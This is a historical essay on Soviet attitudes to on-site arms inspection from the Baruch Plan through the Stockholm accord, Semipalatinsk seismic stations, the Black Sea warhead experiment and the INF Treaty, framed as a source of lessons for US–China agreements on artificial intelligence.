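# Glasnost and Soviet Arms Control Verification: The INF and START Inspections and Their Lessons for AI Agreements with China

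## Why the Soviet Union refused foreign inspectors before 1985

For forty years after the Second World War the Soviet Union kept foreign arms inspectors out of its military sites, but between 1986 and 1991 it let them into missile bases and factories. Did that reversal depend on political change in Moscow, or can a closed state (one without a free press, independent courts or an effective opposition) accept inspectors and stay closed? The same question now applies to the United States and China, which began talks on artificial intelligence in 2026 and have not agreed on any terms of inspection.

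### How states check an arms agreement

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. A state can do some of this without a rival's permission by using its own satellites, radars and seismic stations, which diplomats call national technical means. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot see through a roof or count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, praised national technical means in *Verification*, their study of Soviet policy, for gathering information without prying into military or commercial secrets. They also admitted that even the best sensors leave room for disputes, and that not every state has them.

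In a data exchange, each side declares the number, type, size and location of the items an agreement covers. A declaration alone proves nothing, since the declaring side can lie, but the other side can check it. A missile found at an unlisted location, for example, is evidence of cheating.

In an on-site inspection, foreign inspectors visit a place on the inspected state's territory or under its control. They can answer questions that photographs leave open. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, showed the UN Security Council images of decontamination trucks as proof that Iraq had chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, UN inspectors had already seen the vehicles up close, which were probably water trucks. But inspectors see only the places that an agreement opens to them, and once inside they may notice things that the agreement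 does not cover. The second problem grows with what later scholars called the transparency–security trade-off. This trade-off is most severe in deep verification, which puts foreign inspectors or instruments inside sensitive sites and requires detailed declarations.

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and loosened secrecy and censorship at home, a policy called glasnost, or "openness". In foreign policy he followed what he called new thinking, the doctrine that security must be mutual and that states should seek it by political means. His predecessors had worked from very different assumptions.

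### The Soviet case against inspection

The United States made its first big offer in June 1946 with the Baruch Plan, named after the US delegate who presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The plan would have put the material for atomic bombs under international ownership and given an international agency unlimited inspection of every atomic energy facility. According to a July 1946 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied that sovereignty was a cornerstone of the United Nations and that control of atomic energy belonged to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had a veto there. It wanted a convention banning atomic weapons before any measures to enforce the ban, the reverse of the American order. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that ten members of the commission voted for a report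 that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from being adopted.

Krass wrote in a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that American officials considered a promise to disarm without control an empty gesture, while Soviet officials considered checks on weapons that nobody was dismantling tantamount to espionage. In 1948 Jacob Malik, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, warned that his country would disclose everything and that the other side, having learnt what it wanted, would invent a pretext for dropping disarmament.

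The argument also protected the Soviet bomb programme. Kokeyev and Androsov write openly that Soviet diplomats wanted proposals that would let their country catch up in atomic research if the Americans refused a ban. Under the Baruch Plan, as they saw it, the United States would have kept its bombs while an agency supervised everyone else's research. A. A. Sobolev, a Soviet diplomat, privately told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history.

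At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries swap complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, a plan soon known as Open Skies. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said his government would study it. At the buffet afterwards, Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin and thought the offer was mainly propaganda, according to Eisenhower's account a week later in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative", on the grounds that the flights would only confirm the scraps of information that the intelligence services already had.

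The Soviet government also objected that aerial photographs would show American planners where to aim. Kokeyev and Androsov explain that because the United States had several times as many atomic weapons, accurate targeting might have let it destroy the Soviet arsenal in a first strike. A weaker power depends more on keeping the location of its forces secret, so an equal exchange of photographs would have put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage. This objection seems stronger than the charge of propaganda, but that charge had some basis too. The Arms Control Association concedes that American officials sometimes proposed inspection to embarrass the Soviet side.

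In September 1959, Khrushchev answered critics who said he was hiding something by proposing to the UN General Assembly that all states disarm completely within four years. Inspectors could then go anywhere and photograph anything from the air. His foreign minister went further in 1962 and promised to accept any Western terms of control if the West accepted total disarmament. The offer was consistent with the Soviet argument, and Moscow risked little by making it as long as nobody expected total disarmament to happen.

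### Three inspections or seven

The two sides came close enough on nuclear testing to bargain over the number of inspections. Distant seismic stations often could not tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, while the West wanted twenty. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, and renewed it after the Cuban missile crisis.

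A misunderstanding about the number of inspections then made things worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* says that Khrushchev had meanwhile persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept two or three, and felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more.

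In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, provided they could confirm where they were and move freely within a limited area. Khrushchev answered that inspection was unnecessary and that he was conceding two or three visits only to get an agreement. By April 1963 he was angrier. The *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* summarised a Soviet message that accused the Americans of wanting extra inspections for espionage and of treating the Soviet Union as an inferior. Concern about status recurs throughout the document, which suggests that the dispute was about status as well as secrecy.

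Twelve days later Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev the joint letter in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They wrote that they had come down from about twenty inspections to seven, and that the gap between seven and three "should not be impossible to resolve". They also described a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and leave the procedures for later, while they did not think they could settle a number until they knew how inspectors would work.

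Neither seven inspections nor three would have come near to checking every unidentified seismic event in the Soviet Union. William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, expected 40 or 50 such events a year and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half, according to a *Memorandum for the File* (1963) by the CIA director, John McCone. Seven visits would then have covered about a third of the remaining events, and three visits about one in seven. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could probably hide one small test, or a few, but not a useful series, and Foster personally would have settled for six inspections. His figures support Daley's view, in *Proving the Negative* (2026), that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with. Daley recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on advanced AI.

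On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, had argued that inspectors would look only for tests. Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promises to eat the mice and leave the bacon alone. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where neither side thought it needed inspectors, but left underground testing legal. In 1990 Kokeyev and Androsov regretted that the two sides had not agreed on eleven or twelve inspections a year, which they reckoned would have given the world the experience of more than 300 by then.

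### Satellites in place of inspectors

Satellites improved during the 1960s, and the superpowers turned to limits they could check from orbit. President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States would place "maximum reliance" on national technical means. The Arms Control Association thinks this was probably a key reason why the Soviet Union agreed to start the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. In 1972 the talks produced an interim agreement on offensive missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences and the large radars that serve them. The SALT II treaty followed in 1979, and none of the three agreements provided for inspectors.

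The negotiators limited only what a satellite could see. They counted launchers rather than warheads because nobody could verify the number of warheads without the visits that the Soviet government refused, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains. SALT II also required some weapons to look different from above. For example, a bomber carrying long-range cruise missiles had to have visible features that distinguished it from a similar bomber carrying ordinary bombs. Nobody defined "national technical means". According to SIPRI, American negotiators usually explained the omission by saying that the Soviet side would not recognise US listening posts in third countries as legitimate, and that the US side would not accept a definition that excluded them.

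The arrangement worked for what it covered. By Soviet figures, the Soviet Union had dismantled 616 launchers and heavy bombers under the SALT agreements by 1987, and the United States had dismantled 290. But the arrangement could not have supported a ban on a small mobile missile or a limit on warheads.

### Exceptions to the refusal

The Soviet government had once favoured inspection more than the American government did. In February 1928 it submitted a draft convention on complete disarmament to an international preparatory commission. The draft would have created a permanent verification commission, with delegates from parliaments and workers' organisations, and barred retired officers and large shareholders in arms factories from its control bodies. After the preparatory commission rejected the draft, Soviet diplomats proposed partial cuts on 23 March. The new plan included on-site inspection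 wherever there was a well-founded suspicion of cheating, and permanent monitoring inside arms factories. Most Western states voted it down in April 1929.

Kokeyev and Androsov illustrate American hostility with a State Department directive stating that the United States would not tolerate inspection or observation by foreign bodies or individuals. The directive dates from 1926, so it cannot have been a reply to the Soviet drafts. If anything, the date makes it more telling, because the government of an open society was refusing foreign inspectors on principle before anyone in Moscow had drafted terms. The Soviet drafts are weaker evidence, because they had little prospect of adoption and nobody ever tested whether Soviet factories would have let inspectors in.

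The Soviet Union also made partial offers after the war. In June 1947 it proposed international control of atomic materials and their production. A scientific adviser to the French delegation later wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the scheme was very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check civilian nuclear plants.

The most concrete exception was a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which were underground blasts for engineering projects. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, and they needed to stop either side from presenting a larger weapons test as a civilian blast. Single blasts were not very hard to check, but an engineering project might set off several charges within five seconds, and distant seismometers would register only the total. Observers therefore had to measure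 each explosion at the site. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), a White House summary, describes this on-site observation as something the Soviet Union had "never before permitted on its soil".

Foreign observers were guaranteed access only when the combined yield exceeded 150 kilotons; between 100 and 150 kilotons, access depended on consultation. The *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* sets out the detailed terms. Observers could examine rock samples, watch the hosts lower each explosive into its hole, and measure the yield with their own instruments. The negotiators were plainly guarding against espionage. Observers could not take their own photographs. The hosts took them on request, with instant cameras that the observers supplied, and both sides got a copy. Observers also had to bring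 two identical sets of measuring equipment in sealed containers. The hosts chose which set the observers would use and could keep the other until 30 days after the explosion, presumably to look for hidden devices.

By 1976 Soviet negotiators had accepted that careful rules could contain the danger of spying at construction sites, but not at missile bases. The treaty entered into force only on 11 December 1990, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976). In the test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980, Soviet negotiators moved a little further. Any party could ask for an inspection, and a party that refused would have to give its reasons. Those talks broke down over seismic stations before anyone signed.

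Kokeyev and Androsov date strategic parity, when the two arsenals roughly balanced, to the turn of the 1970s. They call Soviet caution about inspectors before then "understandable", but say that keeping the old position afterwards was "an anachronism" that made other governments doubt the sincerity of Soviet disarmament proposals. As serving diplomats in 1990, they had reason to criticise Gorbachev's predecessors, and they still blame the United States for most of the failed talks, but the dates support their argument. If military weakness had been the whole explanation, the refusal should have faded in the early 1970s. At the missile bases it lasted some fifteen years longer, and they credit its end to the new generation of politicians who came to power after 1985.

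## Stockholm and Semipalatinsk: the first openings, 1986–1989

The first inspections that Gorbachev's government accepted were of army exercises, not nuclear weapons. They were agreed at a conference in Stockholm, where 35 states from both blocs and the neutral countries had been negotiating since January 1984. These were the only East–West arms talks left after Soviet delegates walked out of the nuclear negotiations in late 1983, according to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*. Western governments wanted every state in Europe to announce its large exercises in advance and let others check them, so that nobody could disguise preparations for an attack as training. The Soviet government preferred pledges, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

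The Soviet General Staff had a practical reason to resist openness. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, tried to persuade its head, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, that openness about exercises would expose NATO's aggressive policies. *Lessons Learned from the Process towards CSBMs and Disarmament in Europe* (Lundin 2019) quotes Grinevsky's memoir of the meeting. Ogarkov unfolded a map of a recent exercise, on which five arrows ran into West Germany. Shading along the border marked where Soviet forces would make tens or even hundreds of nuclear strikes. Ogarkov explained that they were training to attack before the enemy did and could not show anyone how. Grinevsky won the later argument and had good reason to make his opponents look alarming. But if the story is accurate, Soviet secrecy, which in the 1950s had hidden a weaker arsenal from an American first strike, now hid preparations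 to strike first.

### The Politburo overrules the marshal

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that the world abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. He accepted on-site inspection, alongside national technical means, for any weapons that an agreement destroyed or limited. This was a real advance on paper, because Khrushchev had offered inspectors free run of the country only in return for total disarmament. But the General Staff had led the drafting, and Kosaka cites evidence that the officers made the plan bold enough to please Gorbachev and unrealistic enough for the West to reject. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Soviet diplomacy did not change profoundly in the following months. By late spring most of the diplomats in Stockholm thought the chance of an agreement was 50 percent or less.

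By then, some Western governments were ready to make concessions on inspection. British officials included some in a compromise they drafted on 17 June, and by 25 June West Germany had a draft that would have replaced on-site inspection with better arrangements for invited observers.

On 26 June Gorbachev took the highly unusual step of bringing an ambassador, Grinevsky, into a Politburo meeting. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had succeeded Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff, opposed on-site inspection. Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. In Hotta's account, Gorbachev, Grinevsky and the new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, overcame resistance from the KGB as well as the military. Lundin, then a junior Swedish diplomat, writes of "harsh instructions" to the military leadership.

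In July, Western diplomats presented a joint package that did not count on inspection. The Soviet government accepted inspection anyway. American negotiators still considered it indispensable, so Moscow was responding to a real demand, but its opponents were divided and some were prepared to settle for less.

At the end of August Akhromeyev went to Stockholm to announce it. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. He addressed the conference in civilian clothes, as first deputy defence minister, and then changed into uniform for a news conference. Gorbachev probably chose him because Western governments could not easily dismiss a promise from the country's senior soldier as propaganda, and because a public promise from Akhromeyev would commit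 the officers who had to carry it out.

### What the Stockholm inspectors could do

Akhromeyev offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft, with no flights over restricted areas. NATO asked for five. They also disagreed about what to count. The Warsaw Pact wanted to cap the inspections each state received, because its seven members would then receive fewer in total than NATO's sixteen. NATO wanted to cap the inspections each state could request, because its members could then request more in total than the Pact's. They settled on the Warsaw Pact's method and a limit of three, which happened to be the number of visits Khrushchev had offered for nuclear tests in 1960.

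The aircraft caused more trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that Soviet negotiators feared foreign planes would spy, while NATO feared the hosts might supply defective ones to thwart an inspection. West German diplomats found a deliberately vague formula under which the two states would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement".

The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) required states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the team within 36, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area their state had named, on the ground, from the air or both. They brought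 their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, whereas under the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions only the hosts could take photographs.

Inspectors could not enter military installations, warships, military vehicles or aircraft, or places that the host normally kept closed. The host had to keep its restricted areas small and could not use them to hide an exercise. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country. The zone ran from the Atlantic to the Urals, so American officers could inspect the western Soviet Union, but Soviet officers could inspect American troops only in Europe. The United States also refused to give notice of naval movements, a demand Gorbachev had dropped in January.

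States had to invite observers to exercises of more than 17,000 troops, even if no one had raised a doubt. Western experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* expected the Warsaw Pact to announce about 80 exercises a year and to open 10 to 15 of them. NATO did not get the yearly data exchange it had sought on the size and location of units in Europe. Inspectors could check whether an exercise matched its announcement, but they had no declared total of troops or tanks to check.

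President Reagan welcomed the first East–West accord to allow inspection of military activities on Soviet territory, but said that agreements to cut forces would need very different provisions (Reagan Library, 1986). Lundin thinks that so few inspections could do little to prevent a surprise attack, and that the breakthrough was one of principle. Still, the system worked in practice. In August 1988, for example, four West German officers spent two days inspecting Soviet and East German troops in East Germany.

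### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

During the Stockholm negotiations, the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov was arranging a different kind of access. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. Reagan declined to follow, citing doubts about verification, and by the spring of 1986 Gorbachev was under pressure to resume testing. Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who advised Gorbachev, wanted to answer Reagan's doubts with an experiment. Hoffman (2010) tells the story in *The Glasnost tours*, using the papers of Vitaly Katayev, an official on the Central Committee staff.

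Amramina and Pilipenko record in *Советско-американский проект* that the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, on 28 May 1986. American scientists would run three seismic stations within 125 miles of the main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists would do the same around the American site in Nevada. Pairs of Americans would take turns living at the Soviet site, according to a July 1986 news report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

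Although the Soviet military strongly opposed the plan, the party leadership approved it on 9 July, the day the Americans began to set up the first station. The CPSU Central Committee's *On building seismic stations* (1986) endorsed a memo of 25 June that carried the names of, among others, the defence minister, a deputy head of the KGB and the minister in charge of building nuclear weapons. It also instructed the party's propaganda department to get an interview with Velikhov into *Pravda* and the American scientists onto television. In the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts*, one of the American seismologists said he strongly suspected motives other than science but still thought the experiments valuable.

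To satisfy the military, Velikhov and Thomas Cochran, the NRDC physicist who led the American side, agreed to switch off the monitors if Soviet testing resumed. The stations could therefore help confirm that the site was quiet, but they could not record a Soviet weapons test at close range or measure its size. They could still establish how small an explosion a permanent network would detect. That depended on the natural noise near the site and on how well the local rock carried seismic waves, and the stations could measure both by recording earthquakes or chemical explosions.

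In September 1987 the team set off chemical charges of 10 and 20 tons near the test site to show how sensitive the stations were, with American congressmen and reporters watching. The legal limit for a nuclear test was 150 kilotons, or 7,500 times the larger charge. The demonstration made it harder to argue that nobody could verify a low limit on testing, although it could not rule out some methods of concealment, such as muffling a small test in a large underground cavity.

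### Moscow in the summer of 1986

The Politburo heard Grinevsky one day after the date on the seismic memo, and the party approved the stations two weeks later. The Soviet Union was still a closed state then. Andrei Sakharov, its best-known dissident, remained in internal exile until December, and voters had no contested national election until March 1989. Gorbachev's foreign policy aide Chernyaev recalls in *1986 год. Послесловие*, his look back at that year, that Gorbachev encouraged glasnost but still saw it as a tool of the party, not as freedom of speech. In *Masterpieces of History*, Savranskaya, Blanton and Zubok describe the top leadership of early July as still dominated by "old thinkers".

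The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April had embarrassed the Soviet leadership. On 3 July, according to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986), Gorbachev complained that officials had silenced an academician during a 1979 discussion about building reactors in densely populated areas. Hotta concludes, however, that the disaster was not the decisive impetus for the Stockholm agreement.

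Gorbachev was able to admit foreign inspectors before he had liberalised much at home. He needed enough authority to overrule the General Staff and the KGB, which he did through the party's ordinary machinery. This is good evidence that a free press or competitive elections need not come first. It is weaker evidence about deep verification, since neither decision opened a missile base, a weapons factory or a working test site.

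### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

By 1988 the Soviet government was willing to open a working test site to help verify the 1974 treaty that set the 150-kiloton limit. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States had ratified the treaty. The limit did little to constrain either country. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) explains that both had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s. But American officials complained that distant seismometers could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough to show whether they stayed within the limit.

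In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured a method that used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. Both sides also took seismic readings to compare the methods. Negotiators then wrote new verification protocols for the 1974 and 1976 treaties, and both treaties finally entered into force.

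In 1986 the Soviet military insisted that American instruments be switched off during a nuclear test, but two years later American weapons scientists were at Semipalatinsk to measure one. The 1988 arrangement was between governments, gave Soviet scientists equal access in Nevada, and served treaties that both sides wanted to bring into force. Under the earlier arrangement, the NRDC could offer its Soviet partners seismic stations in Nevada but no access to an American nuclear test.

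### Looking for a warhead on the Black Sea

Nuclear cruise missiles on ships had become a point of dispute in the talks on strategic weapons. The US Navy opposed a ban, and critics doubted that anyone could verify one. The two governments agreed in December 1987 to run experiments but took no action, so Velikhov and Cochran organised an experiment themselves.

Scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could work. One Soviet academician claimed kilometres. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, a joint American and Soviet study, calculated tens of metres for an ordinary warhead without shielding. On 5 July 1989 the two sides put the question to the test on the *Slava*, a Soviet cruiser anchored off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had removed all but one of her nuclear-armed missiles. Cochran (2011), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, describes seven experiments:

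| Instrument | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors | In helicopters passing the ship | Detected the warhead at about 70 metres |
| Three less precise Soviet gamma-ray detectors | Portable instruments | Added nothing to the American reading |
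| Soviet truck-mounted gamma-ray detector | On a vessel alongside | Detected the ship's steel but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Failed at Yalta, though its operators said it had worked at 40 feet in port |

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) estimated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the American detector would probably have identified the materials at four metres. The Soviet scientists said their helicopters could find warheads at 100 to 150 metres. Some months later Cochran learnt at the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre that Velikhov directed, that the Soviet Union had been using these helicopters to spy on American ships. Shielding or a nearby reactor could hide a warhead from all the methods.

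Yuli Khariton, who directed one of the Soviet weapons design laboratories, objected strenuously to the experiment. He later told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Gorbachev had overruled him and ordered the warhead released. The hosts allowed the Americans only ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood over them to enforce the limit. The Americans got about 24 minutes of data by adding extra periods for setup and calibration.

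Fetter, Cochran and colleagues concluded that such an inspection would not reveal detailed information about a warhead's design. The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and later events gave them some support. Scientists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, compared the published readings with their library of warhead designs. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon fuelled with highly enriched uranium, and he thinks Chinese scientists may have done a similar analysis. He believes the finding did not harm Soviet security. It still revealed more than the hosts had meant to disclose, and a third country could use the data as easily as the country that sent the inspectors.

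The experiment did not lead to an inspection system. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, then the highest-ranking American military officer, rejected Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore, partly because nobody had devised an effective way to verify compliance. In autumn 1991 George Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take such weapons off their surface ships anyway, and both countries did so without a treaty or joint verification.

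### The secret of Sary Shagan

Three days after the Black Sea experiment, Velikhov took the Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan that he had been trying to open since 1987. In 1985 the Pentagon had claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites. Robert Gates, deputy director of the CIA, repeated the claim in November 1986. Velikhov knew it was wrong, and on 7 February 1987 he suggested that Gorbachev invite Americans to come and look.

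Central Committee staff advised against a visit to Sary Shagan, warning that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. Akhromeyev and the head of the KGB were paying attention to the proposal, and on 12 February the Central Committee turned it down. According to Hoffman, the only thing to hide at the site was that Soviet technology was far behind. The refusal let the Pentagon keep using the supposed lasers to win support for its budget, so secrecy probably harmed the Soviet Union more than a visit would have.

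This refusal came less than eight months after Gorbachev had overruled Akhromeyev on Stockholm, which shows how uneven the opening was. Velikhov got permission in September 1987 to show congressmen the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk, but Sary Shagan stayed closed until 8 July 1989. By then the country had held its first contested national elections, and officials could admit to backwardness with much less danger. Von Hippel found lasers of a kind any Western factory could buy and a "computer" made of transistor boards wired together. The staff had been trying to bounce a beam off a satellite but had never succeeded.

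## The INF Treaty: inspectors at Soviet missile sites

When Velikhov's guests reached Sary Shagan in July 1989, American officers had already been inspecting Soviet missile bases for a year under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev had signed in Washington on 8 December 1987. The treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and gave each the right to inspect the places where the other had stored and deployed them.

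The SS-20 worried Western governments more than any other Soviet missile. It was mobile, carried three warheads and could travel 5,000 kilometres. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe, starting in 1983, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. According to the history of the talks in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the Soviets walked out in November 1983 as the American missiles were arriving. The talks resumed in March 1985.

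### Gorbachev drops a condition

At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each country could keep 100 warheads on these missiles, none of them in Europe. Gorbachev again accepted on-site inspection in principle. But he would not conclude a missile agreement unless Reagan restricted work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles.

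On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, urged him in a memo to drop this condition. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which published Soviet and American documents on the talks, Yakovlev's main argument was that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and only a major new initiative could produce an agreement in his last two years as president. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and an offer on missiles would limit the damage to its image in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day, and even the members who later criticised the treaty spoke in favour.

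Yakovlev's reasons had little to do with openness at home. The Soviet military had its own reason to support the treaty, because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets very quickly.

### The American demand for unlimited inspection

On 12 March 1987 American negotiators in Geneva presented their terms for verification. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that inspectors could visit a suspect site at short notice and "on demand", and that the host would have no right to refuse. Each country would also keep about 200 people at the other's missile facilities. An administration official conceded that Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but said the United States would then ask to see the KGB's, so both sides would probably show restraint.

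Few American officials expected Moscow to accept all this. Within days, the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987) described the Soviet side as "threatening to say yes". After demanding strict inspection for six years, the Reagan administration had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see at American bases.

Gorbachev went further on 14 April, when he met the US secretary of state, George Shultz, in Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, he offered more comprehensive verification than the United States was prepared to accept. He also offered to include shorter-range missiles. Shultz wanted these to include the new SS-23, which the Soviet army called the Oka. Soviet officials said it could fly only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. Gorbachev gave it up anyway, and the military criticised him heavily for doing so.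 The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of the missiles.

The written Soviet proposals were more cautious than Gorbachev's offer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a US government staff paper prepared for the Senate, describes a Soviet draft of 27 April. The draft included most of the American measures in some form, but left out inspections of suspect sites and checks on the initial declaration. In a few places it was more intrusive than the American proposal; for example, it would have opened private factories under government contract and American military bases in third countries to inspection.

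By June the United States was asking for a yearly quota of inspections at any facility owned or operated by either government where the missiles might be. The Soviet side was asking for access to American bases all over the world, a demand that would have placed little burden on the Soviet Union because it had far fewer bases abroad. The agency also complained that Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their position, while their government was telling the press that its terms were stricter. The agency's staff wanted the Senate to approve the treaty and had reason to present the American side as the more serious. But the same paper also describes an American retreat, and that account is harder to dismiss as advocacy.

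### Why Washington settled for listed sites

On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to abolish all the missiles, including the 100 warheads that each side would have kept. This made verification easier, because a single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation. If each side had kept some, inspectors would have had to count them, and a hidden missile would have looked the same as a permitted one.

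The United States then reconsidered its demand to inspect suspect sites. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, any right of inspection would be reciprocal, so officials weighed what they might learn in the Soviet Union against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property in the United States. They decided that inspections short of "anywhere, anytime" would better serve American interests.

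Other documents from the period support this account. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, said in 1987 that the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories was dividing the intelligence agencies and worrying some allies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*. According to the official message accompanying the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, the short-notice inspections were meant to protect sensitive intelligence and defence facilities as well as to check Soviet compliance. Dawson (1987), in *Telephone Conservation with Richard Perle, 11/18*, recorded a November call to the White House from Perle, a supporter of strict inspection who had until recently been a senior Pentagon official. Perle complained that an "almost frantic negotiating climate" was producing concessions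 on verification.

The INF Treaty confines inspectors to sites that the two countries had listed. The United States had proposed inspections at "any time and place" but withdrew that demand before signing. The treaty's text therefore does not support the National Security Archive's statement that the Soviet side accepted the proposal and that the treaty was based on it. Nobody can say whether the Soviet government would have let Americans search unlisted sites, because the negotiators never tested Gorbachev's offer. The April draft suggests that it might have been reluctant. Even so, Soviet territory stayed closed to wider searches partly because the United States wanted to protect its own secrets.

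American negotiators wanted inspectors to be able to look inside any structure or container at the listed sites that could hide a missile. Soviet negotiators had assumed that inspectors would count the missiles their hosts showed them. The Americans also wanted inspectors to arrive within hours of naming a site, while the Soviet side argued that the hosts needed time to arrange transport and prepare. Moscow accepted both demands. It was slower to hand over its data, which came in four instalments between 26 October and 2 December, six days before the signing.

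### What each country declared

The two countries exchanged data in a Memorandum of Understanding attached to the treaty. It listed all the missiles, launchers and related equipment that each country possessed on 1 November 1987, with their locations and dimensions. It also contained photographs of the items and a diagram of each site. As of March 1987, the United States had never seen an SS-20, according to the Los Angeles Times. Each country updated its data after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and every six months after that.

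Until they were destroyed, the missiles could be kept only at listed sites or moved between them, and no move could take more than 25 days. The country that owned the missiles had to report each move within 48 hours of completing it. These rules made satellites more useful, because satellites could be used to look for missiles at unlisted places where inspectors had no right to go.

The declared dimensions determined which spaces inspectors could search, so both countries checked them at the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Commander John Williams of the US Navy led a team to six Soviet sites, where it picked one missile of each type at random and measured and weighed it. The team did the same with launchers and other equipment, and American inspectors used these figures from then on. A Soviet team took equivalent measurements of the American missiles.

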